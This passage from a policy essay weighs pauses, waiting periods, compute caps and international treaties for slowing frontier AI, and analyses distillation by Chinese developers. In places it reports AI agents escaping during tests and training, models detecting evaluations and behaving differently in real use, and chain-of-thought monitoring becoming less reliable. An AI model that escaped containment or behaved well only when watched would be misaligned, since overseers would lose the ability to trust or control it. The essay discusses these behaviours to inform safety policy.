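Research of this second kind can continue whether or not the frontier stops, and a halt gives it more time before the next generation arrives. Research on the newest models benefits only if the halt leaves researchers free to use them. A delay in pretraining allows this, because existing models keep running. OpenAI's September pause helped less, because it covered evaluation of the most capable models as well as training. Anthropic's suspension of outside hacking tests had a similar drawback. Both companies had reason to stop, as agents had escaped during tests and training, but they also stopped collecting some of the evidence alignment researchers need. OpenAI seems to have recognised this problem in August, when it moved safety and alignment work into secured environments first.

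A long halt has a different disadvantage. Researchers would learn a great deal from current models in the first months, then probably less, because they couldn't study the failures of later models. After several years, Amodei's comparison with bacteria could apply again, this time to the models of 2026. The AI Futures Project would presumably reply that researchers are very far from learning all they can from these models, and the failures of 2026 suggest that the Project is right.

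### When a model recognises the test

Time spent on alignment is useful only if researchers can tell whether the work succeeded. In its prospectus, Anthropic calls a model's ability to detect that it is being tested a "significant limitation" on judging its safety. A model that detects a test can behave well during it and differently in actual use. If researchers then train the model to score better, they may make it more honest or only better at detecting tests.

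Altman and Brockman also say that models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. Developers rely heavily on *chain-of-thought monitoring*, in which another program or a person reads the reasoning that a model writes before acting. This works only while the written reasoning reflects what the model is doing. In September, three days after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*).

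On 22 November Pachocki proposed a common limit on capability. Developers would promise not to cross it until researchers reached a definite milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. He would measure capability partly by *perplexity*, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If *p*ᵢ is the probability that a model gave to the word fragment that actually came next, and the text has *N* fragments, then

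log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ.

A lower loss means better predictions. OpenAI measured a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. If the loss uses natural logarithms, these models typically gave the correct text fragment a probability of about 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68.

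Perplexity could help decide where developers should stop, but it can't show that a model is safe enough for them to continue, because an honest model and a deceptive one may predict text equally well. It also doesn't measure how much a model improves by reasoning step by step. Developers test on different texts, so their figures are hard to compare, and outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

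These difficulties strengthen the case for a delay, because a halt at least keeps models from becoming harder to monitor while researchers look for better methods. Pachocki expects the problem to get worse soon. AI-discovered advances in basic training methods could arrive as early as 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. But weak measurement makes it hard to know when to end a delay. A developer might stop for a year, see better scores and resume with a model that has the same faults.

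### One or two years, or many

Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project want many years, rather than Amodei's extra year or two, partly because they are addressing a different problem. Amodei wants much less risk from models as they reach critical levels of capability, while Lifland wants high confidence about superintelligent AI. Researchers could remove most of the danger from the next two generations of models and still be far from having that confidence.

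Altman and Brockman propose a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which developers would raise as safety methods improve. If everyone kept to it, researchers would need to solve alignment only up to the current limit before moving to the next. Lifland's requirement would then apply only to the last steps. The proposal doesn't identify anyone who would enforce the limit.

Amodei and Mowshowitz (2026) also disagree about how well present methods will work on later models. Amodei believes that careful training, better ways to look inside a model and a willingness to hold it back can make the risks "very small". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz calls this a belief in operational excellence and moderate caution. He accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but thinks the standard Anthropic holds up for others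 is still far too low for superintelligence.

Help from AI matters to both estimates. Amodei expects well-built AI systems to be among the best defences against badly built ones. Lifland says his view already accounts for the companies' plans, which he calls nebulous, to speed up safety research with AI. The automated-researcher study gives those plans some support for failures that people can define and score, but Lifland's doubt is about a problem that researchers can't yet define well enough to hand over to AI.

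The dispute exists inside Anthropic too. Evan Hubinger, one of its safety researchers, puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within ten years at over 10%, according to Dagens PS. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. That promise depends on Anthropic recognising the evidence, which is less likely when models can detect that they are being tested.

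The value of a delay depends on how long the research takes, which nobody knows. Let *F*(*t*) be the probability that *t* years are enough, *a* the years available without a delay, and *d* the length of the delay. The delay raises the chance of finishing in time by

*F*(*a* + *d*) − *F*(*a*).

Suppose researchers would have only one year without a delay. Someone who thinks the work will take between one and three years, with every length in that range equally likely, would expect a one-year delay to raise the chance of success from zero to 50%. Someone who thinks it will take between 3 and 13 years would expect no gain from that delay, but would expect each year of delay after the second to add 10 percentage points. Two people can therefore agree that alignment is urgent and still disagree about whether a one-year delay is worthwhile. These numbers are invented, and neither Amodei nor Lifland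 has endorsed them. The formula also treats success as all or nothing, although half-finished research may reduce the risk.

The events of 2026 are weak evidence for either estimate, because the companies paused for weeks and Amodei is asking for years. A year or two seems long enough to make models like the present ones much more reliable, since researchers can reproduce many of their failures and test the fixes. Amodei's optimism is much less well supported for systems far more capable than the people overseeing them, because no one has such a system to study and the tools for checking present models are already getting worse. Lifland's longer estimate is safer to plan with for those systems, although it is also a judgement.

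### Why followers take away less of this benefit

Protection against misuse is only as good as the least protected capable model, because a criminal will choose that one. Followers are less likely to undo the benefit of alignment research. While they remain below the capability level at which the leaders paused, they are building kinds of systems that researchers have already had time to study. Their models may misbehave, but probably in familiar ways. Followers can also copy safety methods. Amodei expects other companies to adopt technical safety advances once somebody publishes them, and an open-weight developer has a commercial reason to use any method that makes its models more reliable.

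In the worked illustration, the halt delays first arrival by six months more than it delays public arrival, whether followers continue at half or full speed. Alignment researchers, who need time before first arrival, therefore gain six months more than people defending against misuse.

This advantage disappears if the leaders pause at a level that is already dangerous. If they stopped at a model whose agents could take over a large part of the internet by themselves, every follower that caught up could lose control of its own swarm of agents, even without exceeding the leaders.

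Once followers pass the level where the leaders paused, they have the most capable models, and the leaders' researchers are no longer the first to see new failures. If the followers publish their weights, those researchers can at least study the new models. But the extra months help only if the follower that first builds a hazardous system has adopted what the others learned. It is more likely to adopt an inexpensive training method than one that makes its models slower or less capable. Stolen weights would bring followers to the leaders' level sooner, so Anthropic's decision to secure its weights before training the next model also protects the time available for alignment research.

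Containment is much harder to pass on to followers than alignment. A developer that publishes a model's weights also publishes the effects of its alignment training, which remain unless somebody trains them away. The isolated computers, network controls and 30-minute alerts do not come with the weights, because they protect only the data centre where engineers installed them. Most of the work OpenAI reported from its pauses was containment.

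## A slowdown by the United States alone

OpenAI and Anthropic paused voluntarily, and an American competitor may overtake a company that slows down alone. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's November essay, cites his estimate that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A federal law would hold them all to the same pace. It would not bind Chinese developers, who by the same estimate are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. Once that lead runs out, the law would delay AI worldwide only as much as slowing American developers also slows Chinese ones.

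Most of the proposals of autumn 2026 target *recursive self-improvement*, a loop in which AI models help researchers build better models, which then help even more. Amodei thinks today's AI can't yet build its own successor without people, but may be able to soon. A weaker version of the loop is probably running already. According to Freedom Bunker, METR found in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the speed-up to AI doing AI research. Outsiders can't check that figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative.

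### How each proposal acts on the loop

Amodei wants Congress to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a significantly more capable model to help improve future ones, and to let a qualified agency lengthen it. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, quotes him comparing the wait to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the reaction under control. Researchers keep working during the wait, but with the older model. Anthropic's 14-day trial works the same way and exempts alignment and security work. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work is exempt.

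The AI Futures Project suggests a stricter version, in which companies could do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The public would then usually get a model before its maker could use it to build the next one.

A *compute cap* limits how much computing power a company uses to make its models more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) describe a company that uses 64% of its computing power for this research and 19% to serve customers. Under their proposal, it might use 19% for the research, 51% for customers, and more than before for safety work. A cap slows the loop at every point, because researchers need computing power both for their own experiments and to run AI assistants.

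Companies could cheat on either rule by doing the forbidden research on computers that nobody monitors. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) therefore proposes that companies account for all their computing power and let outside auditors check the accounts, even if the only restriction is a waiting period. In the longer version of the cap proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) estimate that strong auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even when a company tries to deceive the auditors. If that means 6% of all its computing power, a company with a 15% cap could be using 21%.

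Amodei also wants the government to be able to block a model when its risks are unacceptable, whether the model is on sale or used only inside the company. Blocking stops the loop at one model until its developer has adequate safeguards, and causes no delay if they are ready. Deciding what counts as adequate is difficult. In an example from the AI Futures Project, full-speed development carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and strict risk limits reduce this to 40% while the US stays ahead of China. For three companies, that works out at about 1% per company per month. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Nobody can measure the risk of an AI takeover to within one percentage point, and Lifland now advises against relying on this kind of judgement to set the pace.

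Holding models longer before release leaves the research loop running, as Anthropic's hold on Mythos did. It might even speed the loop up, because a company has more computing power for research while it isn't serving the new model to customers. ChinaTalk still considers this option because American regulation seems to be moving toward longer holds and because they affect Chinese developers differently.

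### Why a six-week pause may cost three days

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much delay several of these measures would cause.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week pretraining pause | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
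| 60–90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 15% compute cap from January 2027 | The "intelligence explosion", when the loop runs away | About a year |

The figures for pauses and waiting periods are medians of wide distributions. The 60–90-day estimate assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, an assumption Lifland calls generous. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid it by improving its models in many small steps. The estimate for the cap is rougher, and Larsen and Dean say they aren't very confident in any detail of their proposal.

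A pretraining pause is a one-time delay to a single training run. During the pause, researchers keep testing new methods and post-training the models they have. They can use what they learned when the run starts, so they recover almost all of the lost time.

A waiting period recurs with every new model, and each one costs only the extra speed that the new model would have given. Suppose research proceeds at speed *r*₀ with the old model and *r*₁ with the new one. In a waiting period of *W* days, researchers do work that would have taken them *W* × *r*₀/*r*₁ days with the new model, so they lose

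*W* × (1 − *r*₀/*r*₁)

days. If the new model makes research 10% faster, a 75-day wait costs about a week. If it doubles the speed, the wait costs more than five weeks.

When improvements come in many small steps, the total time lost is roughly *W* × ln *R*, where *R* is the total factor by which AI speeds up research before the milestone. A 75-day wait delays the milestone by about 82 days if AI triples the speed of research, and by about 146 days if AI makes research seven times as fast. This formula gives delays similar in size to those from the AI Futures Project's model, and it shows why the second milestone slips further than the first. However, it is too simple to replace that model, and it doesn't hold if several new AI models arrive within one waiting period.

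A waiting period does little if AI turns out not to speed up research much. The AI Futures Project counts this as an advantage, since sceptics of runaway self-improvement should expect the rule to be very little burden. A compute cap slows progress even if AI speeds up research only slightly. It adds more of its delay early on, while models are less capable, whereas a waiting period adds more later, when the project thinks time is most valuable.

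The one-year delay that Larsen and Dean attribute to a 15% cap is longer than the American lead over Chinese developers, so the cap would put those developers ahead unless it slowed them too.

### The Institute for Progress estimate

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has estimated how much Chinese developers depend on American ones, according to ChinaTalk. The estimate starts with computing power, of which the leading American companies have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones, counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how capability has grown with compute in the past, the institute calculates that this advantage alone should put the Americans about 13 months ahead.

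Each doubling of compute buys a roughly constant amount of progress. Sixteen is four doublings, so 13 months works out at 3.25 months per doubling. If an American company has *C* times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, its lead in months is about

3.25 × log₂ *C*.

This is why ChinaTalk argues that American developers could give up a large share of their compute and lose less of their lead than one might expect. Halving their compute would shorten the lead from 13 months to just under 10.

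The institute then estimates that distillation recovers about 6.5 of the 13 months, which leaves the Americans 6.5 months ahead. This is close to the lag of about seven months that Epoch AI observes. Evidence on how much distillation recovers is scarce and includes experiments by DeepSeek. In one, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

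The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the result depends on which compute ratio goes into the formula. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) gives the American advantage as 9 to 1 for the two countries as a whole and about 3.5 to 1 between one leading American company and a Chinese counterpart. A ratio of 9 to 1 implies a lead of about 10 months, so distillation would recover only three or four of those months. At 3.5 to 1, compute accounts for a lead of about six months, nearly the whole observed gap, and distillation would hardly matter.

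Other estimates don't settle the question. The Hindustan Times article cites Saif Khan, who thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. But Khan has also written on pacing, with Fist and colleagues, in the Institute for Progress's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, so his estimate may not be independent. The gap itself has varied from 4 to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Half the lead is a reasonable central guess for the value of distillation, but the evidence is also consistent with a much smaller value.

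### Slower training and later release

ChinaTalk suggests the true figure is somewhat above 6.5 months because distillation is only one part of drafting. It estimates that China would be 13 or 14 months behind without any drafting.

If American companies train more slowly, Chinese developers have fewer new models to distil, fewer proven methods to copy and less worth stealing. They can still catch up with the level the Americans have already reached, so the gap narrows at first. After that they have to make advances on their own. ChinaTalk expects restrictions on compute or on AI research to eliminate a good part of the American lead, but probably not all of it.

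If American companies train at full speed but release their models later, their best models keep improving while Chinese developers learn from older ones. Suppose distillation puts Chinese developers about six months ahead of where they would otherwise be, and American companies hold every model for an extra six months. Chinese developers then have to learn from models that are about six months older, and the gap between the best models on each side stays about the same or grows.

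But a release hold closes only some of the routes. Thieves can steal an unreleased model, and researchers who change jobs take what they know with them. Knowing that something is possible also helps competitors. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes a "four minute mile" effect, in which one developer's breakthrough persuades others to try to repeat it. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release despite limited public information. Competitors would have learned what to aim for from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April even if no outsider had ever used the model.

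Waiting periods restrict how American companies use a new model internally, but not when they release it to customers. If a company sells the model during the wait, a Chinese developer who gets access through a reseller can distil it or use it to write research code, while the American developer has to work with the older one. A waiting period for the maker should therefore come with a hold on general release that is at least as long. The AI Futures Project likes that its nine-month rule would put models in public hands before their makers could use them for research. This would give society more time to react, but it would also let followers use the models for research before their makers could.

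The project's earlier plan for safety research has a similar problem. It would require companies to spend perhaps 25% of their compute on safety work and publish nearly all the code and results. This would discourage companies from secretly using that compute for capability research, because they would have to share the work with competitors. But Chinese developers could also read whatever was published.

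### How much distillation American companies can stop

In April, Toner (2026) told the US Senate about an Anthropic report on three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. The companies had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges that Anthropic judged to be attempts at distillation. The Hindustan Times article says that by September Anthropic had counted more than 180 million messages in five months from five Chinese companies.

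A model's step-by-step reasoning is the most valuable thing to copy. Cheung (2026), in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*, calls it the most expensive capability to build. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide this reasoning. ChinaTalk reports that people hired by OpenAI to recover hidden reasoning used to succeed in 54% of attempts and now succeed in under 1%. Anthropic says its measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, but it expects them to find workarounds.

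Distillers have several ways to get training data from closed models. Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' prompts and answers as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved greatly after training on the reconstructions. In programming, a distiller may not need the reasoning at all. The model's actions, such as editing a file or running a test, happen on the customer's computer, and anyone can check whether the finished code works. This is bad for safety because automated AI research and hacking both depend on programming skill.

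Only one Chinese developer may need to succeed in distilling an American model. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that others can then freely distil from that developer's model. If the developer publishes the weights, nobody can count or block the requests used to distil it.

Stopping distillation and slowing down have overlapping effects on followers, though they are often presented as reinforcing each other. If hiding models' reasoning already deprives Chinese developers of most of what they used to copy, they fall further behind, which gives American companies more room to slow down. But the slowdown then deprives Chinese developers of little more, because they have already learned to work without that material. Hindustan Times suggests that American companies may come to regret cutting their rivals off.

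### Chinese innovation

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) grants that outputs from frontier models give a new reasoning model an efficient start, but denies that they are the main source of Chinese progress, and expects no great slowdown if Chinese developers lost access to them. China has the research skill. More than half the world's leading AI researchers are of Chinese origin, by one count of papers at a major conference, and 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* notes that more and more of those who study in China stay there to work.

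Chinese developers have made important discoveries, especially in running models cheaply. But ChinaTalk argues that these discoveries also spread to American companies, and that companies with more compute can test more ideas. I see no reason in the evidence to doubt this.

 The harder question is what Chinese developers would do if there were nothing left to copy.

Some Chinese companies already want to stop copying. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he did this partly to avoid angering the White House, but he also argued that copying Claude could only close the gap and would make it hard to overtake Claude. A long American slowdown would push other Chinese companies to stop copying too. They might do badly at first, since much of their work has gone into reproducing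 American products, but after a year or two of practice they could be more dangerous competitors than they are now.

### What more computing power buys

Parrack's argument that the United States could slow down without falling behind depends less on distillation. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute lets an American company do research about 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese company with equally capable AI. The American company could therefore match Chinese research speed with a fraction of its compute and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers.

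His figures can be used to estimate the effect of the 15% cap. A company that cut research from 64% to 15% of its compute would keep just under a quarter of its research compute. Its 3.5 to 1 advantage over its Chinese counterpart would become a disadvantage of about 0.8 to 1, and its research would be roughly 10% slower. At that rate a seven-month lead would shrink by only about a month a year, before counting any gains the follower makes from drafting. This is more encouraging than the comparison between a one-year delay and a seven-month lead, but the 64% comes from an invented example, and the figure of 1.9 for how many times as fast American research has been is a rough estimate. If American research had really been that much faster for years, the gap should have kept growing, so either drafting made up the difference or the figure is too high.

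A stronger objection, from CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, is that a country's total compute matters less than how much one company can assemble. China could concentrate its chips in a single developer, and CSIS thinks it has enough to match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 processors. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) notes that even American companies spent only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models, so a country with much less can still do one large run. CSIS expects this to get harder by 2030, when a single run may need millions of processors.

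Chip supply currently favours the Americans. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic believes that tighter export controls and less distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The company has a commercial interest in both, but some outside evidence suggests that the controls work. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the US has tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies in other Asian countries. It also reports that Zhipu (Z.ai) has reportedly postponed releases for lack of processors, and that the gap could grow to nine months.

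A larger lead would allow a longer slowdown if the US government were willing to use it. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports that she asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down. Trying to widen the lead by automating AI research faster would also bring on the danger that the slowdown is meant to postpone.

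American companies also aren't on course to protect their weights from theft by a foreign government, and Parrack lists time to fix this as one benefit of pacing. He also suggests that a steadier pace may set companies back less than it seems, because OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release.

### Customers and researchers

American companies would lose some revenue in a slowdown, but Chinese companies wouldn't necessarily gain it, as ChinaTalk observes. The six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours, partly because it is hard to make money from models that anyone can download.

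The effect also depends on the kind of slowdown. A compute cap frees processors to serve customers, so existing American models could become cheaper and more available. Holding new models back for longer has the opposite effect. If American companies hold each new model for six more months, and open-weight models arrive about four months after a comparable closed model goes on sale, customers could find an open model as good as anything they can buy from the Americans. This would last until open-weight developers ran short of newer models to learn from.

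Researchers might also leave a company that gave them less computing power. A Chinese company could rarely offer them more, and a national rule would apply equally to every frontier developer in the US. Researchers would be more likely to move to a country with plenty of chips and no cap, so American allies that host large data centres would need similar rules.

### How much later open-weight models would arrive

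The leading open-weight models come from China, and an American law would affect them only indirectly. We can use the two estimates of what followers could do alone to calculate how much time even a complete, indefinite American halt would gain.

The Institute for Progress estimates that Chinese developers trail American ones by 6.5 months with distillation and would trail by 13 without it. If Chinese developers' own compute and methods keep improving at the old rate, an American halt of any length would delay them by at most 6.5 months in reaching any given capability. On Parrack's figures, they would catch up with the halted frontier in 6.5 months and then advance at a little over half its old speed, so the delay would be longer for more distant capabilities.

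| Hazard's distance beyond the frontier when the halt begins | No halt | Halt, Institute for Progress figures | Halt, Parrack's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Month 12.5 | Month 19 | Month 18 |
| 24 months | Month 30.5 | Month 37 | Month 52 |

Neither the institute nor Parrack has made this calculation, and it assumes that Chinese developers keep publishing their weights as soon as they can. For a hazard that is close, both sets of figures give about half a year. That would be enough for many software patches but not for most of the biological defences. For a hazard two years away, they differ by 15 months, and the difference depends on whether Chinese developers would slow to half speed without a leader, a situation nobody has observed.

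A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would do much less. If its full effect spread to the followers, it would delay public arrival by about two months for capabilities that appear around the time AI research becomes fully automated. If none of the effect spread, public arrival would not change and the adaptation buffer would shrink by about two months.

Later release is the only one of these measures that could lengthen the buffer. It can delay public arrival by as much time as followers gain from access to American models, which is up to about 6.5 months on the institute's figures. It would have to be combined with a waiting period or a compute cap to delay first arrival as well.

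## An international halt lasting a decade

If American developers stopped alone, Chinese developers would match the halted frontier in about half a year and keep advancing. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, give a similar figure and add that if China stopped too, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want a halt that covers every country able to train a frontier model. Two other groups published plans for international agreements in 2026. Under a halt this broad, no follower would be free to overtake the leaders, so how long it lasted would depend on whether governments kept to it and how quickly training got cheaper.

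### What would stop, and what would continue

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Their draft treaty would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. DeepSeek trained V3 with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the limit would force developers to do smaller runs than they do now.

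Existing services such as ChatGPT would keep running. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored data centre. Companies could still build specialised systems for medicine or self-driving cars, but research into better general training methods and more efficient AI chips would stop.

Under the *hardwired pause*, factories would instead stop making chips that can train frontier models and switch to *inference-only* chips, which run finished models but restrict some of the operations that training needs. More than two dozen researchers proposed this in a working paper in early October 2026, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. A chip could even have the weights of one approved model built into its circuits. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, who co-wrote the paper,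 note in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* that such chips already exist. They sell poorly because a better model soon replaces the one inside, and a pause would remove that drawback. Inspectors would register the old training chips and monitor them until they went out of use. The English version of the essay, in Mint, adds that scientists could keep some training chips in internationally governed "preserves" for declared research.

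The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes Plan A, which is a slowdown more than a halt. The American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Buteau's summary in *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast*, they ban runaway self-improvement, and developers make their research transparent while companies in many countries catch up to near the frontier. Research on aligning and controlling AI continues. AI also keeps improving, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans have paid work, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

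The groups also differ on how long their plans could last. Thomas Larsen, one of Plan A's authors, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. Eichengreen and his co-authors think the hardwired pause could hold for a decade or more, depending on how fast training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues set no end date and think decades may be necessary. They think a five-year halt might greatly reduce the risk but might not be enough. They suggest lifting the limits only after alignment researchers have spent years solving problems and agree that their methods would work on superintelligence.

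Someone has to decide when such conditions are met. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would have to agree on every policy change, so either could keep the halt in place. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises Plan A for having no decision procedures, although the plan details how to make all computing visible to governments. This gap is serious because Plan A lets capability rise, and the two governments would have to keep deciding how fast it can safely do so.

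Neither government has agreed to any of this, and Holliday thinks finding the political will may be the hardest part. Lifland would accept either Plan A or the MIRI draft. If China refused both and seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down.

### Models people have already downloaded

Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025, many of them open. The draft doesn't ban their use, but it limits further training of any existing model to 10²³ operations.

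That limit is a tenth of the one for new models, but it may still leave room for large improvements. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 from GLM-5.2 by post-training alone, though outsiders don't know how many operations that took. A group that ignored the rules could do 10²³ operations in about ten weeks on 16 H100s, a cluster too small for inspectors to look for. The same chips could run most open-weight models for as long as the hardware lasted. The largest, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, need a server close to the 16-chip limit.

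The hardwired-pause essay does not discuss open-weight models, but its design could restrict them more than the MIRI draft would. If new chips ran only approved models, unapproved models would become harder to run as old AI chips wore out, which usually takes only a few years. But people could keep running small models on gaming computers unless governments restricted those chips as well.

Plan A would probably help open-weight developers, because transparent research would let them see how the leading developers train their models. Governments that could see all large-scale computing might notice somebody running a dangerous model in a data centre, but not on a machine in an office.

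### How fast training gets cheaper

Algorithmic efficiency can keep rising after governments limit compute. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls about threefold a year, and the MIRI draft uses their figure. Epoch AI's December 2025 estimate is about sixfold a year, with a wide range. A MIRI researcher has estimated that the number falls 16- to 60-fold a year for capability levels that some model has already reached.

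The MIRI researcher's figure is so much higher partly because it measures the compute needed to catch up. The other two measure how much more can be done with a given amount of compute as methods improve, so they also indicate how fast a leader with fixed compute could advance. A follower can save compute by building on the leader's work and by training a small model for only the abilities it wants to match. Some small models may also match the larger one only on the tests researchers happened to use. These savings run out once the follower has caught up, so the 16-to-60 range doesn't predict how fast the frontier would move.

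*Effective compute* combines the two sources of progress by multiplying the number of training operations by the efficiency of the methods. If compute grows *c* times a year and efficiency *e* times, a *G*-fold gain in effective compute takes

*t* = ln *G* / ln(*c* × *e*)

years. Suppose a dangerous capability needs a thousandfold gain, and compute for the largest runs would grow fivefold a year without a halt.

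| Efficiency gain per year | Compute grows 5 times a year | Compute frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.6 years | 6.3 years |
| 6 times | 2.0 years | 3.9 years |

Freezing compute makes the wait about 2.5 times as long in the first row and 1.9 times as long in the second, whatever the size of the gain. A hazard one year away at full speed would arrive after about 2.5 years in the first case and 1.9 in the second. A hazard would have to be at least four years away at full speed for a freeze to stretch the wait to ten years. A freeze at today's scale would therefore provide a useful amount of extra time, but far less than a decade for the hazards that Amodei and Lifland expect soon.

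The MIRI draft would gain more time because its limit is far below today's frontier. Suppose the best model at the start of the halt took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, 500 times the limit. Developers who obeyed the limit would need a 500-fold gain in efficiency to match that model, and another thousandfold gain to reach the dangerous capability. Together, these gains would take about 12 years if efficiency improved threefold a year, or a little over seven if it improved sixfold. Distillation could shorten the time needed to match the existing model.

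### A fixed limit loses its force

Now suppose somebody only wants to reproduce the model that took 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If the number of operations needed falls by a factor of three each year, then after two years it is 5 × 10²⁶ / 3², or about 5.6 × 10²⁵, which is still 56 times the draft's limit. If it falls by a factor of 16 each year, it is 5 × 10²⁶ / 16², or about 2 × 10²⁴, only twice the limit. The next table shows when such a run would fall below each of the draft's two thresholds.

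| Efficiency gain per year | Below 10²⁴ (legal with approval) | Below 10²² (no approval needed) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5.7 years | 9.8 years |
| 6 times | 3.5 years | 6.0 years |
| 16 times | 2.2 years | 3.9 years |
| 60 times | 1.5 years | 2.6 years |

After about ten years, even at the slowest rate, anyone with 16 H100s could reproduce the model in a week without telling the authorities. The two lower rows are more doubtful over several years. There must be some limit to how small a model can be while keeping the same knowledge and skill, so the fastest rates are unlikely to continue down to 10²².

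Cheating would also become harder to detect. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, Nautilus reports, and Fithian argues that nobody could easily hide an effort of that size. If the number of chips needed fell threefold a year, after five years a cheat could reproduce Astra in the same time with about 400 of them. At sixfold a year, 13 would be enough. Going well beyond Astra, which the hardwired pause is mainly meant to prevent, would take more chips, but that number would fall at the same rate.

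Governments can respond by lowering the limits. In an emergency, the MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body do so immediately for 30 days. After that, the United States and China would both have to approve. But each reduction brings more legitimate work and smaller clusters under inspection. *Is a pause enforceable?* suggests that every such policy may have a breakdown point, below which training runs are too small to police. Scher and colleagues expect the trend to reach consumer computers eventually if nothing interrupts it. They doubt that governments could monitor such computers and think it would be wrong to try.

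### Whether methods would improve without large experiments

These rates come from years in which developers could run ever larger experiments. Some methods help large models much more than small ones, and some that look promising in small tests fail in large ones. If most past progress depended on scale, efficiency would rise more slowly during a halt, even if governments left research alone. At 1.5 times a year, the thousandfold gain would take 17 years instead of 6.3.

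The history of the transformer, the design behind almost all of today's language models, gives some support to both sides. Ho and colleagues credit it with a 7.2-fold reduction in operations, equal to about two years' progress. The Google researchers who introduced it in 2017 trained their large version on eight processors in three and a half days, using about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. That is less than 1/400 of the level at which the MIRI draft requires approval, so the draft's training limits wouldn't have prevented the discovery. But other researchers needed much larger runs to learn how well the design worked at scale. Under the draft, they could have suspected that the design was important but couldn't have confirmed it.

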